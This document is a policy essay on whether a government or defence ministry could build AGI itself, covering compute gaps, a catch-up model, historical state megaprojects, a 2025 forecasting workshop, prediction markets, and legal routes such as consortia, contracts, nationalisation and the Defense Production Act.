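An open-weight model is a model whose developer has published its trained parameters. A ministry can download it, run it on a classified network and train it further on its own data, without paying for the original pretraining. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a six-month lag amounts to a roughly fourfold gap in effective compute (the square root of 15), far less than the gap in hardware. But developers usually do not release the training data or the full training method, so the ministry could not build the next model itself and would have only the last release to work with if developers stopped publishing.

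Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower collects many tasks, sends them to the stronger model, throws away the bad answers and trains its own model to reproduce the good ones. This takes much less compute than reinforcement learning from scratch, because the trial and error already happened when the stronger model was trained. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because the final training run accounts for only part of the compute behind them.

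To distil a stronger model, however, the follower needs access to it. Developers can block accounts that send suspicious numbers of queries, hide the model's reasoning, and forbid distillation in their terms of use. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. A defence ministry might negotiate permission to distil a model as part of a purchase, but it could not distil one that the developer had never let it use.

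A state can acquire the methods themselves by hiring researchers or by spying. A researcher who changes employer knows which experiments failed, and this can save a newcomer months of compute. A thief with access to a finished model could easily carry it away, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fit on a portable one-terabyte drive. But a stolen model has the same drawback as a downloaded one, and stolen methods go out of date as the leader finds better ones. Intelligence services would give some states an advantage over a commercial latecomer in getting models and methods this way. The government of the country where the leading companies are based needs those services less, since it can use the law instead.

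Open weights, distillation, hiring and theft help a follower approach capabilities the leader has already reached. To overtake a leader that is still advancing, the follower also needs to do its own research.

### What widens the gap

If a company keeps its methods secret and doesn't release its best models, followers have nothing recent to copy or distil.

AI that speeds up research could matter more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report on Anthropic that the company has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is roughly twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a much smaller speed-up in overall AI progress, of 1.15 to 1.2-fold. It estimates that engineering work is 1.6 times faster, but engineering is only one part of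 research labour, and research also needs compute for experiments.

The size of the research speedup matters a lot for a follower. Suppose effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year. If research ran 1.2 times as fast, effective compute would grow about 26-fold a year (15^1.2). At 1.7 times, the figure that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's report, it would grow about 100-fold.

A government can buy some of the same help, since companies sell AI models that write code and run experiments, and this would speed up its own researchers too. The gap widens to the extent that a company's internal models are better than the ones it sells, or that it has more chips to run them on.

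### Is know-how or hardware the harder barrier?

Anthropic puts the training compute for most of its 2026 Claude models at under 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that backslashN says includes reinforcement learning. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer could in theory do that much arithmetic in a little over two months at 40% of its peak speed. The government has therefore owned enough hardware to train most of these models since before Anthropic released them. It uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and a machine's theoretical speed can overstate its usefulness for training. Still, a shortage of chips is not the main reason no national laboratory has produced a comparable model.

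xAI is a good test of what money and hardware can do for a latecomer. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, recruited from established laboratories, and built the first stage of Colossus in about four months. Two years after the founding, Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 on the scale of Ho and colleagues and slightly below GPT-5. But developers had pretrained no other model on as much data, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Its successor, SpaceXAI, now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at a single site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates, and one of the users of that site is Anthropic. There may be good commercial reasons for renting chips to a rival. It also suggests that Anthropic could get more out of them.

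A state may also need to catch up in hardware. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies find better methods by running thousands of experiments, so the modest size of a final training run leaves out most of the compute used to learn how to do it. The next runs may also be much larger. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy El Capitan for more than two and a half years.

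For the United States, know-how looks harder to get than chips. It could buy, rent or requisition enough chips within a couple of years, but the people who know how to use them can refuse to work for it. Most other countries would struggle to get either. A state that only wanted to reproduce last year's best model could do so with modest hardware and a few dozen of the right people, but one that wanted to lead would also need far more hardware to find methods that nobody else has.

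### How long would it take?

A simple model shows which of these numbers matter most. Suppose the frontier is *R* times ahead of the state, grows by a factor *f* each year, and the state grows by a factor *s*. After *t* years the frontier is R · (f/s)^t times ahead. The state draws level when this equals 1, which happens after

t = ln(R) / ln(s/f) years

If *s* is no larger than *f*, the state never catches up.

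The first three rows of the table use made-up inputs, including a frontier 100 times ahead. The other four use measured inputs. In those rows, *R* is 34, the ratio of Colossus 2 in November 2026 to El Capitan, and the growth rates come from Pilz and colleagues and from OpenAI's fleet.

| Case | R | f | s | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: fast frontier, faster state | 100 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
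| Illustrative: slow frontier | 100 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Illustrative: stalled frontier | 100 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Companies and state both at their 2019–2025 rates | 34 | 2.7 | 1.9 | Never |
| Companies at that rate, state growing as fast as OpenAI did | 34 | 2.7 | 4 | 9 |
| Companies stalled, state at its 2019–2025 rate | 34 | 1 | 1.9 | 5½ |
| Companies stalled, state growing as fast as OpenAI did | 34 | 1 | 4 | 2½ |

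At recent rates, a later date would leave the state further behind. Eight more years would widen the gap from 34-fold to about 550-fold. If the companies stopped expanding, however, the state could close the 34-fold gap in five and a half years without a crash programme, by improving its machines as fast as it did between 2019 and 2025. A stall would help the state more than a crash programme would, since closing the gap while the companies kept growing would take nine years even if the state quadrupled its capacity every year.

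A partial slowdown lies between these cases. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs could stop getting longer around 2027. If that happened and nothing made up for the lost growth, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of about fivefold. That is still faster than public machines grew at any point in the period Pilz and colleagues studied.

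The value of *R* is rough because El Capitan's figure dates from March 2025. If the best public machine kept improving 1.9-fold a year, the true ratio by November 2026 was closer to 12. The difference has a limited effect on the catch-up time, which depends on the logarithm of *R*. With a ratio of 12 instead of 34, a state would need about four years rather than five and a half to catch up if the companies stalled. At recent rates of growth, it would still never catch up.

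The model leaves out several things that could change the answer a lot.

This calculation counts only chips. A state that caught up in hardware could still be years behind in methods, though it could probably copy most of them from leading developers whose progress had stalled while it built up its hardware. The growth rates are also linked, since a chip shortage would slow both sides and a state that bought millions of chips would raise prices for everyone.

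It is also unrealistic to assume steady growth. A budget that quadruples each year goes from $1 billion to about $1 trillion in five years, and no legislature would approve that for long. But if the companies had stopped, the state would have a fixed target. At the price xAI paid for the first Colossus, about $7 billion for 200,000 chips, a machine the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $50 billion, and less with newer chips. The Pentagon could make that purchase, though it would be a large one. The target might soon rise, since Oracle is building a site for OpenAI that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

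Parity may also be the wrong goal, since AGI is a fixed standard that a state could reach without ever drawing level.

Finally, the catch-up period begins only when the state starts to build. If companies are growing 2.7-fold a year and the state will later grow fourfold a year, a year spent arguing over the budget delays parity by about three and a half years. If the companies have stalled, the delay is one year. This calculation would not apply if a government seized the companies' data centres.

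## What do past state programmes and expert forecasts suggest?

Governments have several times built a very difficult technology within a decade of deciding to, twice after starting behind a rival. They have also spent ten years and a lot of money on AI programmes that missed their goals. These cases differ from AI in important ways, but they give some idea of what a state project needs to succeed.

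### State projects that succeeded

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, carried out its first test in July 1945, just under three years after General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942. It cost about $2 billion, or around $30 billion in today's money. More than 80% of that went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an article co-written by a serving American general for the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the Army with building whole towns at the three sites in under two years. Private firms did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But atomic bombs had no commercial market, so no company was ahead of the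 Army or offering the physicists huge salaries to work elsewhere.

The Soviet Union started a small bomb programme in 1943 and made it a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, when the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. No reliable cost figure exists, partly because prisoners did much of the construction. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians commonly estimate that this saved a year or two. Finding and processing enough uranium took most of the time, and spies could do little to speed that up.

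The Soviet bomb programme shows how a state can reproduce a technology that already exists. Its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make one. A government that reproduced AGI a few years after a company had built it would be in a similar position.

The United States began the space race behind the Soviet Union, which put the first person in orbit in April 1961. Wernher von Braun, the American government's leading rocket engineer, advised racing to land on the Moon. A landing would take about ten times the performance of the rockets the Soviets then had, so their head start would matter little. Apollo landed two astronauts in July 1969 and cost about $25 billion in total, or well over $200 billion in today's money. The Soviet leadership committed to a landing only in 1964, divided the work among rival design bureaus, and lost all four of the giant rockets it launched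 between 1969 and 1972.

Von Braun's reasoning applies to AI if AGI needs a new method, because a new method would shrink the leading companies' head start. However, NASA was racing another government, which had its own budget fights and bureaucracy.

The Human Genome Project is the closest precedent for a state racing a company. American government agencies launched it with foreign partners in October 1990, planning to spend $3 billion over 15 years to read all of human DNA. In May 1998, when the public laboratories had finished only a few per cent of the genome, the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do the job in three years for about $300 million. Celera planned to use a faster method that the public project had rejected as too error-prone. The public laboratories then concentrated their work in a few large centres, bought large numbers of new sequencing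 machines, many of them from Celera's sister company, and brought their deadline forward. The two sides announced drafts together in June 2000. The public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

The Human Genome Project shows that a state can speed up a lot when a company threatens to beat it. But the project had been running for eight years before Celera was founded, and it already employed many of the best people in the field. It also published its data daily, and Celera used that data to assemble its own version of the genome. A government starting on AGI now would be a late entrant, as Celera was, but it would not have a faster method, and the companies would not be publishing their best work for it to use.

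### State projects that failed

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build machines that could reason and understand ordinary language. It spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) over ten years. The engineers built working parallel computers. But the project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine derives what follows, and on special hardware to run it. Ordinary commercial processors improved so fast that the special hardware soon had no advantage, and most later progress in AI came from systems that learn from data.

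DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had spent about $1 billion by 1993. DARPA promised a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The money paid for useful work on parallel computing and chip design, but the breakthroughs in machine intelligence that the plan had scheduled did not happen. New managers cut the AI work in the late 1980s, and the programme drifted towards high-performance computing in general.

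Both governments had money and had recognised the importance of AI, if anything decades too early, but they lacked a method that worked. This matters if AGI arrives after 2030, because one possible reason for the delay is that current methods are missing something. A ministry that chose its approach in 2028 could spend the next decade on the wrong one. Companies could make the same mistake, but there are several of them, and investors can abandon a failed approach more easily than a ministry can.

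The successful projects aimed at targets that scientists already understood fairly well, and much of the remaining work was engineering and construction. The bomb and the Moon landing also had no commercial buyers. An AGI project in late 2026 would involve plenty of construction, and researchers have a reasonable idea of how to proceed, but commercial demand is enormous. If a financial crash destroyed that demand, the Manhattan Project would be a much better comparison.

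A government that started an AGI project in January 2027 and worked at the pace of the Manhattan Project would finish in late 2029. At the pace of the Soviet bomb project it would finish in early 2031, and at Apollo's pace in early 2035. These dates are optimistic because they come only from projects that succeeded. Most of the range falls after 2030, which supports Campos and Ace's view that a state has much of a chance only if AGI arrives late.

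### Are nuclear weapons a special case?

The Manhattan Project is the main comparison in the debate about state-built AGI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds them useful as a warning against leaving huge decisions to single individuals.

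The essay that compared AI with electricity, a reply to Aschenbrenner, mainly argues that nuclear weapons are an outlier because the government oversees so much of the supply chain and is the only customer. Most military technology relies on a large private industry and adds a few secret steps. A stealth bomber, for example, needs steel, electricity, computers and jet engines, all of which private firms make. A rival could buy or copy most of these but would still lack the particular engineers and blueprints needed to build the bomber. If AGI is a general input like electricity, a military can get it from a company, combine it with classified data and software, and protect only what it has added.

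This depends on how much a military has to add. One reader of the essay replied that what matters is which step a rival would find hard to reproduce. The last few steps are the hard ones for a bomber, but they look easy for AI. The reader worked at a start-up where a few engineers built effective software around a model in only a few months. The hard step in AI is the enormous training run, much as enriching the uranium is the hard step in making a nuclear bomb. But a spy can copy a trained model and can't copy enriched uranium, so a government that wanted to keep AGI from a rival would have to protect the model itself, and probably the research behind it.

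The reply is persuasive about secrecy, and it becomes stronger as general models get better without special additions. But it gives a government a reason to control the companies' security, not to build the model itself. There is also a practical objection to a state monopoly. Poneman (2024) wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that it was already too late for governments to monopolise the development of AI. CSIS reaches a similar view from the Army's perspective. Its article argues that AI rests on known mathematics and model designs, and that most innovation lies in refining them and getting chips, which calls for a large network of firms more than for secluded scientists. That was true of published methods, but the companies' unpublished methods have since become more important.

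Another discussion under the essay considered what would happen if AI that can do many ordinary jobs arrived several years before AI that can do AI research. Governments would see the effect on the economy and have time to take control of most of the world's large data centres before anyone could train the more dangerous kind. If the two arrived together, the warning would come too late. The METR evidence from Anthropic counts against the first scenario, because AI seems to be speeding up AI research while people still do most other office work. Governments might still get enough warning if AGI arrives late.

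Unlike the bomb, the internet passed from government to companies. The Pentagon's research agency began funding the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, in 1966 with about $1 million, when the telephone company AT&T saw little use for such a network. The first computers connected in 1969. The government led while the technology was young and unprofitable, and companies took over in the 1990s, once there was money to be made. Campos and Ace's scenario requires the opposite order, with companies leading first and a government overtaking them later, and none of the cases here followed it.

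### The 2025 forecasting workshop

It is easy to pick historical cases that suit an argument. The most systematic attempt to turn such cases into a probability is a three-hour online workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held in 2025. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the workshop, which brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

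The organisers asked about a threshold they called AIR-10 rather than about AGI. AIR-10 is an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and model designs. In principle, judges could test for it by comparing what some teams achieve in ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 with what others achieve in one week with the new system, without knowing which results are which. AIR-10 could well arrive before AGI, since a system might be superb at AI research and still worse than people at other work. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic is based on a broader measure, but it suggests that AIR-10 was still some way off in October 2026.

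Participants assumed that someone in the United States first develops AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires it. The project had to meet the same two conditions as building AGI (control over the training and possession of the finished model), so a company could still do all the technical work. The power to halt training without receiving the model would not count.

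The workshop used the IDEA protocol, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Participants made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then saw each other's forecasts under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies, argued about their disagreements and made final forecasts. The organisers averaged these final forecasts. IDEA does not require the group to agree, unlike some versions of the older Delphi method.

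The average estimate was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and experts 40%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and these ranges averaged 11–61%. Of the 34%, participants gave 14 points to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9 to a single company under a voluntary contract, 4 to a government laboratory, 4 to nationalisation partway through the project, and 3 to a company compelled by law.

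Participants gave a 4% probability to a government laboratory doing all the work itself, the arrangement closest to what Campos and Ace imagined. They gave most of the probability to arrangements in which the state directs companies already at the frontier. Four participants pointed out that government laboratories were far behind in computing power and especially in talent, and the organisers noted that no effort to catch up existed.

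Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it (experts gave 53% and forecasters 40%). Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control if AIR-10 arrives in the United States by 2035. Participants who leaned towards military control said that national security would be the main reason for having a project, and that Congress is more willing to fund defence. Others noted that the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and that military control might exclude foreign researchers.

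Only eleven people took part, and they did not persuade each other of much. Their initial forecasts predicted their final ones very well (R² = 0.9), and their intervals were on average slightly wider at the end than at the beginning. The gap between experts and forecasters is also hard to interpret, because people who have worked in government may know better what it can do, or they may overrate its importance. The result is good evidence against being confident either way, but it gives someone whose estimate was already 20% or 50% little reason to change it.

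### What the record of past technologies shows

The organisers gave participants a dataset of 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups, along with the share of each group that government-led projects had built.

| Type of technology | How the organisers chose the cases | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | Historically significant, highly cited American models | 23% |
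| General-purpose technologies | Used across the whole economy | 40% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | A serious field was explicitly trying to build it | 63% |
| Megaprojects | Cost more than 0.1% of US GDP in the years they ran | 78% |

Advanced AI belongs in all five groups, so the answer depends on which similarity matters most. A statistical model that treated the groups as equally informative gave 59%, with a 90% interval of 21–88%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts slightly after seeing the data, but their final average stayed well below 59%.

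They were probably right to discount it. Megaprojects have the highest share, and they were included because governments can afford things that no company can. That reason is now much weaker. With US GDP at about $30 trillion, the threshold for a megaproject is about $30 billion a year, and OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. The low share for past AI developments is also a weak guide, because most notable AI models of the past were not weapons or matters of state, and AGI might be both.

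The dataset also includes only technologies that were built, so it can show how often the government was the builder, but not how often governments succeed when they try to build something. The Strategic Computing Initiative's thinking machines, for example, are missing because they were never built. The organisers also left out projects that were not purely American, including the Human Genome Project, which would have counted in the state's favour.

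In the dataset, consortia and private contracts were the most common types of government-led project, and there were no nationalisations. On a simple average of the five groups, the military or intelligence services would have controlled about 77% of the government-led projects, compared with the 46% that participants forecast for AI. The organisers calculated the 77% figure only after the workshop, so participants could not respond to it. One participant said that government-led technology projects had become rarer since the Cold War, which is a reason to expect less military control now.

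### Does a later date raise the odds?

The workshop did not forecast early and late arrival separately. It asked only about arrival by 2035, so the 34% is an average over all arrival dates from the following year to 2035. In explaining their forecasts, four of the 11 participants argued that AIR-10 might come within several years, before a slow-moving government could carry out a plan. Three thought the government would more likely acquire a system after a company had built it and its importance was obvious. One expected the laboratories to pass the threshold "without any government attention", because faster research is much less striking than, for example, help with building a biological weapon.

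*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reaches the same conclusion about timing as Campos and Ace. If AIR-10 came within a few years, a government-led project would almost certainly have to rely on private talent, through a contractor or a consortium. The government could conceivably gather the people and resources to build it in-house only if it came later, though the organisers gave no probability for this.

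The overall forecast of 34% is compatible with either a large or a modest effect of timing. Suppose participants thought that AIR-10, if it arrived by 2035, had a 60% chance of arriving before 2031 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2031–35. If they gave a government-led project a 20% chance in the early case, they must have given it 55% in the late case for the total to be 34% (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 55%). If they gave it 30% in the early case, the late figure would be 40%. Nobody asked participants for these numbers, and the true ones could lie outside this range.

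In the same calculation, raising the chance of arrival before 2031 from 60% to 85% would lower the overall figure from 34% to about 25% in the first version and about 32% in the second. Anyone who accepts the short forecasts of November 2026 should therefore probably lower the workshop's number somewhat. But faster progress also frightens governments. Three participants thought a national security imperative, particularly China coming close to matching American AI, would make a government project more likely, and five said an adversary's breakthrough could lead Washington to compel a company to build the system.

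### Newer forecasts

The workshop's organisers contrasted Aschenbrenner's prediction with a Metaculus forecast, in which users gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI". A mid-2025 copy of Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) shows a similar figure, 15%, compared with 76% for a for-profit company. On a related question, Metaculus users gave a 10% chance in October 2024 that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. In the second half of 2026, they still gave this only an 11% chance, compared with 87% for a for-profit corporation.

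Much of the gap between this 11% and the workshop's 34% may come from definitions. The workshop counted a company that trains a model under government direction as a government-led project, but a Metaculus user could reasonably count it as a for-profit company. The workshop gave a combined 8% to the two scenarios in which the state itself finishes building AGI, a government laboratory and nationalisation. That is close to Metaculus's figure, although Metaculus also includes other countries' governments and has no 2035 cut-off. Both groups seem to think it unlikely that civil servants or soldiers will build AGI in their own laboratory, and the workshop thought it considerably more likely that they would direct a company's work.

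Forecasts of a government takeover are higher. In late 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave it a 20% chance of happening before 2029. On Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, the price in March 2026 implied a 37% chance that the government would take operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). By June the implied chance was 40%, according to Octagon AI. These questions are much easier to satisfy than the workshop's, because they count any AI company, even one far from the frontier, and the government could take control after the important model was finished. The forecasts are evidence that people take state control seriously, but not that they expect the state to build AGI first.

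In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey, conducted from April to June 2026, of 362 people's expectations for the world in 2035. By then, 54% expected the ability to build frontier AI to have spread to dozens of states and other actors, while 46% expected two or three actors to hold it. Few chose anything in between. If the majority is right, many governments could have their own frontier models by 2035, as Campos and Ace's argument would suggest. However, the respondents were mostly foreign policy specialists, and the older ones were much more likely to expect diffusion. Only 32% of those aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The survey did not cover who would build AGI first, but according to CFR, three-quarters of respondents expected non-state actors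 to gain leverage over states, so most were not forecasting a return to government leadership.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was June 2027 in July 2025. By the second half of 2026 it had moved later, to February 2028, with a quarter of the probability after July 2033. Over roughly the same period, forecasts of AGI itself moved earlier. 80,000 Hours reported the site's median for the first general AI system as 2033 in February 2026, and by the second half of that year it was November 2030.

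If we take the two medians at face value, a national project would have about two years and nine months to reach AGI before someone else did. Groves, who had no company ahead of him, needed two years and ten months to build the atomic bomb.

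## By what routes could a defence organisation obtain AGI?

A defence ministry that wants AGI could build its own laboratory, lead a consortium of companies, hire a single company, nationalise a project that a company has already started, or order a company to do the work. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought a consortium was the most likely route and a ministry laboratory was unlikely. All five routes would count as building AGI, not just buying or controlling it. They differ most in how much they depend on companies and researchers agreeing to take part.

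### What people have proposed

In *IV. The Project*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the US government to neglect AGI until a frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping novices make biological weapons, and then to act all at once, as it did over Covid in March 2020. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Most of them would probably not work for the military. He imagined a joint venture between laboratories, cloud companies and the government, which would have a relationship with the Pentagon much like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

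The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to obtain AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. But the two steps it asks for would leave the work with companies. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. Two commissioners were still promoting the idea in a February 2025 interview with Axios (2025).

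The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, came closer to proposing a military laboratory in its January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. The memo recommended an AGI cluster on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge and the White House's AI czar overseeing the work. A base would offer quick permits and military engineers. The memo also suggested running several such projects at once at "an affordable cost", which seems optimistic given what OpenAI alone now spends on compute.

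Congress has not created any such programme. In mid-2026 The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* described smaller steps. A June executive order set up a voluntary 30-day channel for the government to test new models before release, and President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading laboratories. Anthropic had meanwhile kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. This was close to the kind of shock Aschenbrenner had in mind, but the government responded by asking for access. The period in which he expected a government programme runs until the end of 2028.

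### A government laboratory

In this route the ministry makes the decisions, employs the researchers and holds the model, and taxpayers pay for everything. The ministry needs no new power over companies, but in the United States it does need Congress to appropriate the money, as the Constitution requires. The Pentagon starts preparing a budget roughly two years before it spends the money.

Stopgap budgets cause further delay. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a temporary law that continues the previous year's spending. Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, reports that the September 2026 stopgap bars agencies from starting any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the law, *Division A*, the Pentagon also can't use the money for new multiyear contracts unless the law makes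 an exception. An AGI programme on the Commission's model would need such contracts. In an emergency, Congress would probably make an exception.

The staff need not be civil servants. Companies and universities run the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories under contract, and Poneman counts over 95,000 contractor staff there, overseen by some 14,000 federal officials. This arrangement makes hiring more flexible but would not close the pay gap with AI companies.

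xAI took about two years to get close to the frontier with a single owner, market salaries and no security clearances. A public laboratory would probably take five or more, counting the wait for its first budget. It would most likely fail at recruitment.

### A consortium led by the government

In a consortium, a government office sets the goals and the schedule, and several companies lend researchers, chips and methods. The researchers usually stay on their companies' payrolls. The government and the companies share the cost, and they have to agree on who holds the finished model.

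Competitors who pool their research risk breaking antitrust law. The Defense Production Act of 1950, the main American law for directing industry towards defence, lets the government sponsor "voluntary agreements" among companies and gives the companies that join a defence against antitrust claims. The companies could sign an agreement within months, but merging their work would probably take a year or two.

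Fourteen American chip companies tried something similar in 1987, when they formed a consortium called SEMATECH. The Pentagon paid roughly $100 million a year, about half of its costs. The members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods, so SEMATECH soon turned to helping the firms that supplied their equipment. AI companies guard their methods at least as closely. They could share a data centre and keep their research separate, much as Idaho National Laboratory helps competing reactor designers without passing on their secrets. But such a consortium would not pool much know-how.

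Merging the laboratories could also weaken security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is even partly true, a merger could give a spy in one company access to the work of all of them.

### A single contractor

The Pentagon could pay one company to train a model to its specification. The company would employ the researchers and run the training, and the contract would let the Pentagon stop the training. Existing procurement law allows this, and the Pentagon can use flexible contracts called "other transactions" to avoid many of the usual rules. Setting up the contract could take a few months.

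The contract would have to specify who holds the model. Under the Pentagon's standard terms, the government gets unlimited rights in software developed entirely at its expense, but much narrower rights in software a company paid for itself. An AI company would already have spent tens of billions of dollars of its own on research, so the ministry would have to bargain for anything more than a licence.

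A contract also makes secrecy easier. The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, so it can't classify research that a private laboratory does for itself. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office impose a secrecy order on a private invention when a defence agency objects to publication. But these orders mostly apply to inventions in patent applications, and AI companies keep many of their best methods out of patents. Export controls cover some of what these orders miss, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States.

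The weakness of this route is that the ministry would depend on one supplier. The leading laboratories often overtake each other, so the ministry could be tied to one that has fallen behind. A supplier may also refuse some military uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

### Nationalisation part-way through

The government could wait until a company has nearly built AGI and then take over the company or its project. Officials would then make the decisions, and the Treasury would compensate the owners. The government would hold the model and hope to keep the researchers.

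The US president would almost certainly need authority from Congress to seize a company's AGI. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that the president could not do so without authority from Congress. One older seizure power survives in the Military Selective Service Act, but it covers plants whose owners refuse compulsory orders for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. It is far from clear that a general-purpose AI model would qualify.

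The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, more than half of the Pentagon's annual budget. The government could spend less by buying only a controlling stake, or a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions.

Congress can move fast in a crisis. In July 2008 it passed a law that let regulators take over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the regulators did so in early September. But those companies were failing, while a laboratory close to building AGI would have rich investors and good lawyers to contest a takeover.

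If a government took over an AI company, employees could still leave and take their knowledge with them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and the board agreed to reinstate him within a week. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier-lab engineer writing as jhallard, describes a hypothetical scenario in which a slower takeover goes wrong. A few senior researchers resign, others stop working late, and investors lose confidence. The government then rescues the company in return for board seats, but competitors have already overtaken it.

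### Legal compulsion

The government could instead leave the company in private hands and order it to train a model. The company would keep its staff and receive payment, and the order would determine what it had to deliver.

Officials would probably use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make a company accept a government contract and put it ahead of other work. The agency placing the order rates it. A supplier must fill "DO" orders before unrated ones, and "DX" orders before both. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few top-priority programmes, such as the Trident nuclear missile. Suppliers normally have ten working days to accept or reject a DX order, and they must pass the rating on to their own suppliers. A wilful violation can lead to a year in prison. If the Pentagon placed a DX order for 500,000 AI chips, Nvidia would have to fill it before delivering to OpenAI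 or Google, at the normal price.

The Act also covers electricity. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule issued in December, sets out how the department can place rated orders for energy. Suppliers must accept these orders, with some exceptions (Headwaters Wire, *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures*, 2026).

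Those exceptions matter for AI. Under the Pentagon's version of the system, a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply, a service it does not perform, or something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The Pentagon could therefore probably get priority access to a company's commercial model, but it would have a weaker claim to an unreleased model and a weaker claim still to a new training run. jhallard points out that it is unclear whether the Act can compel new products even as simple as masks and ventilators. A training run is a harder case because nobody can specify in advance exactly what it will produce.

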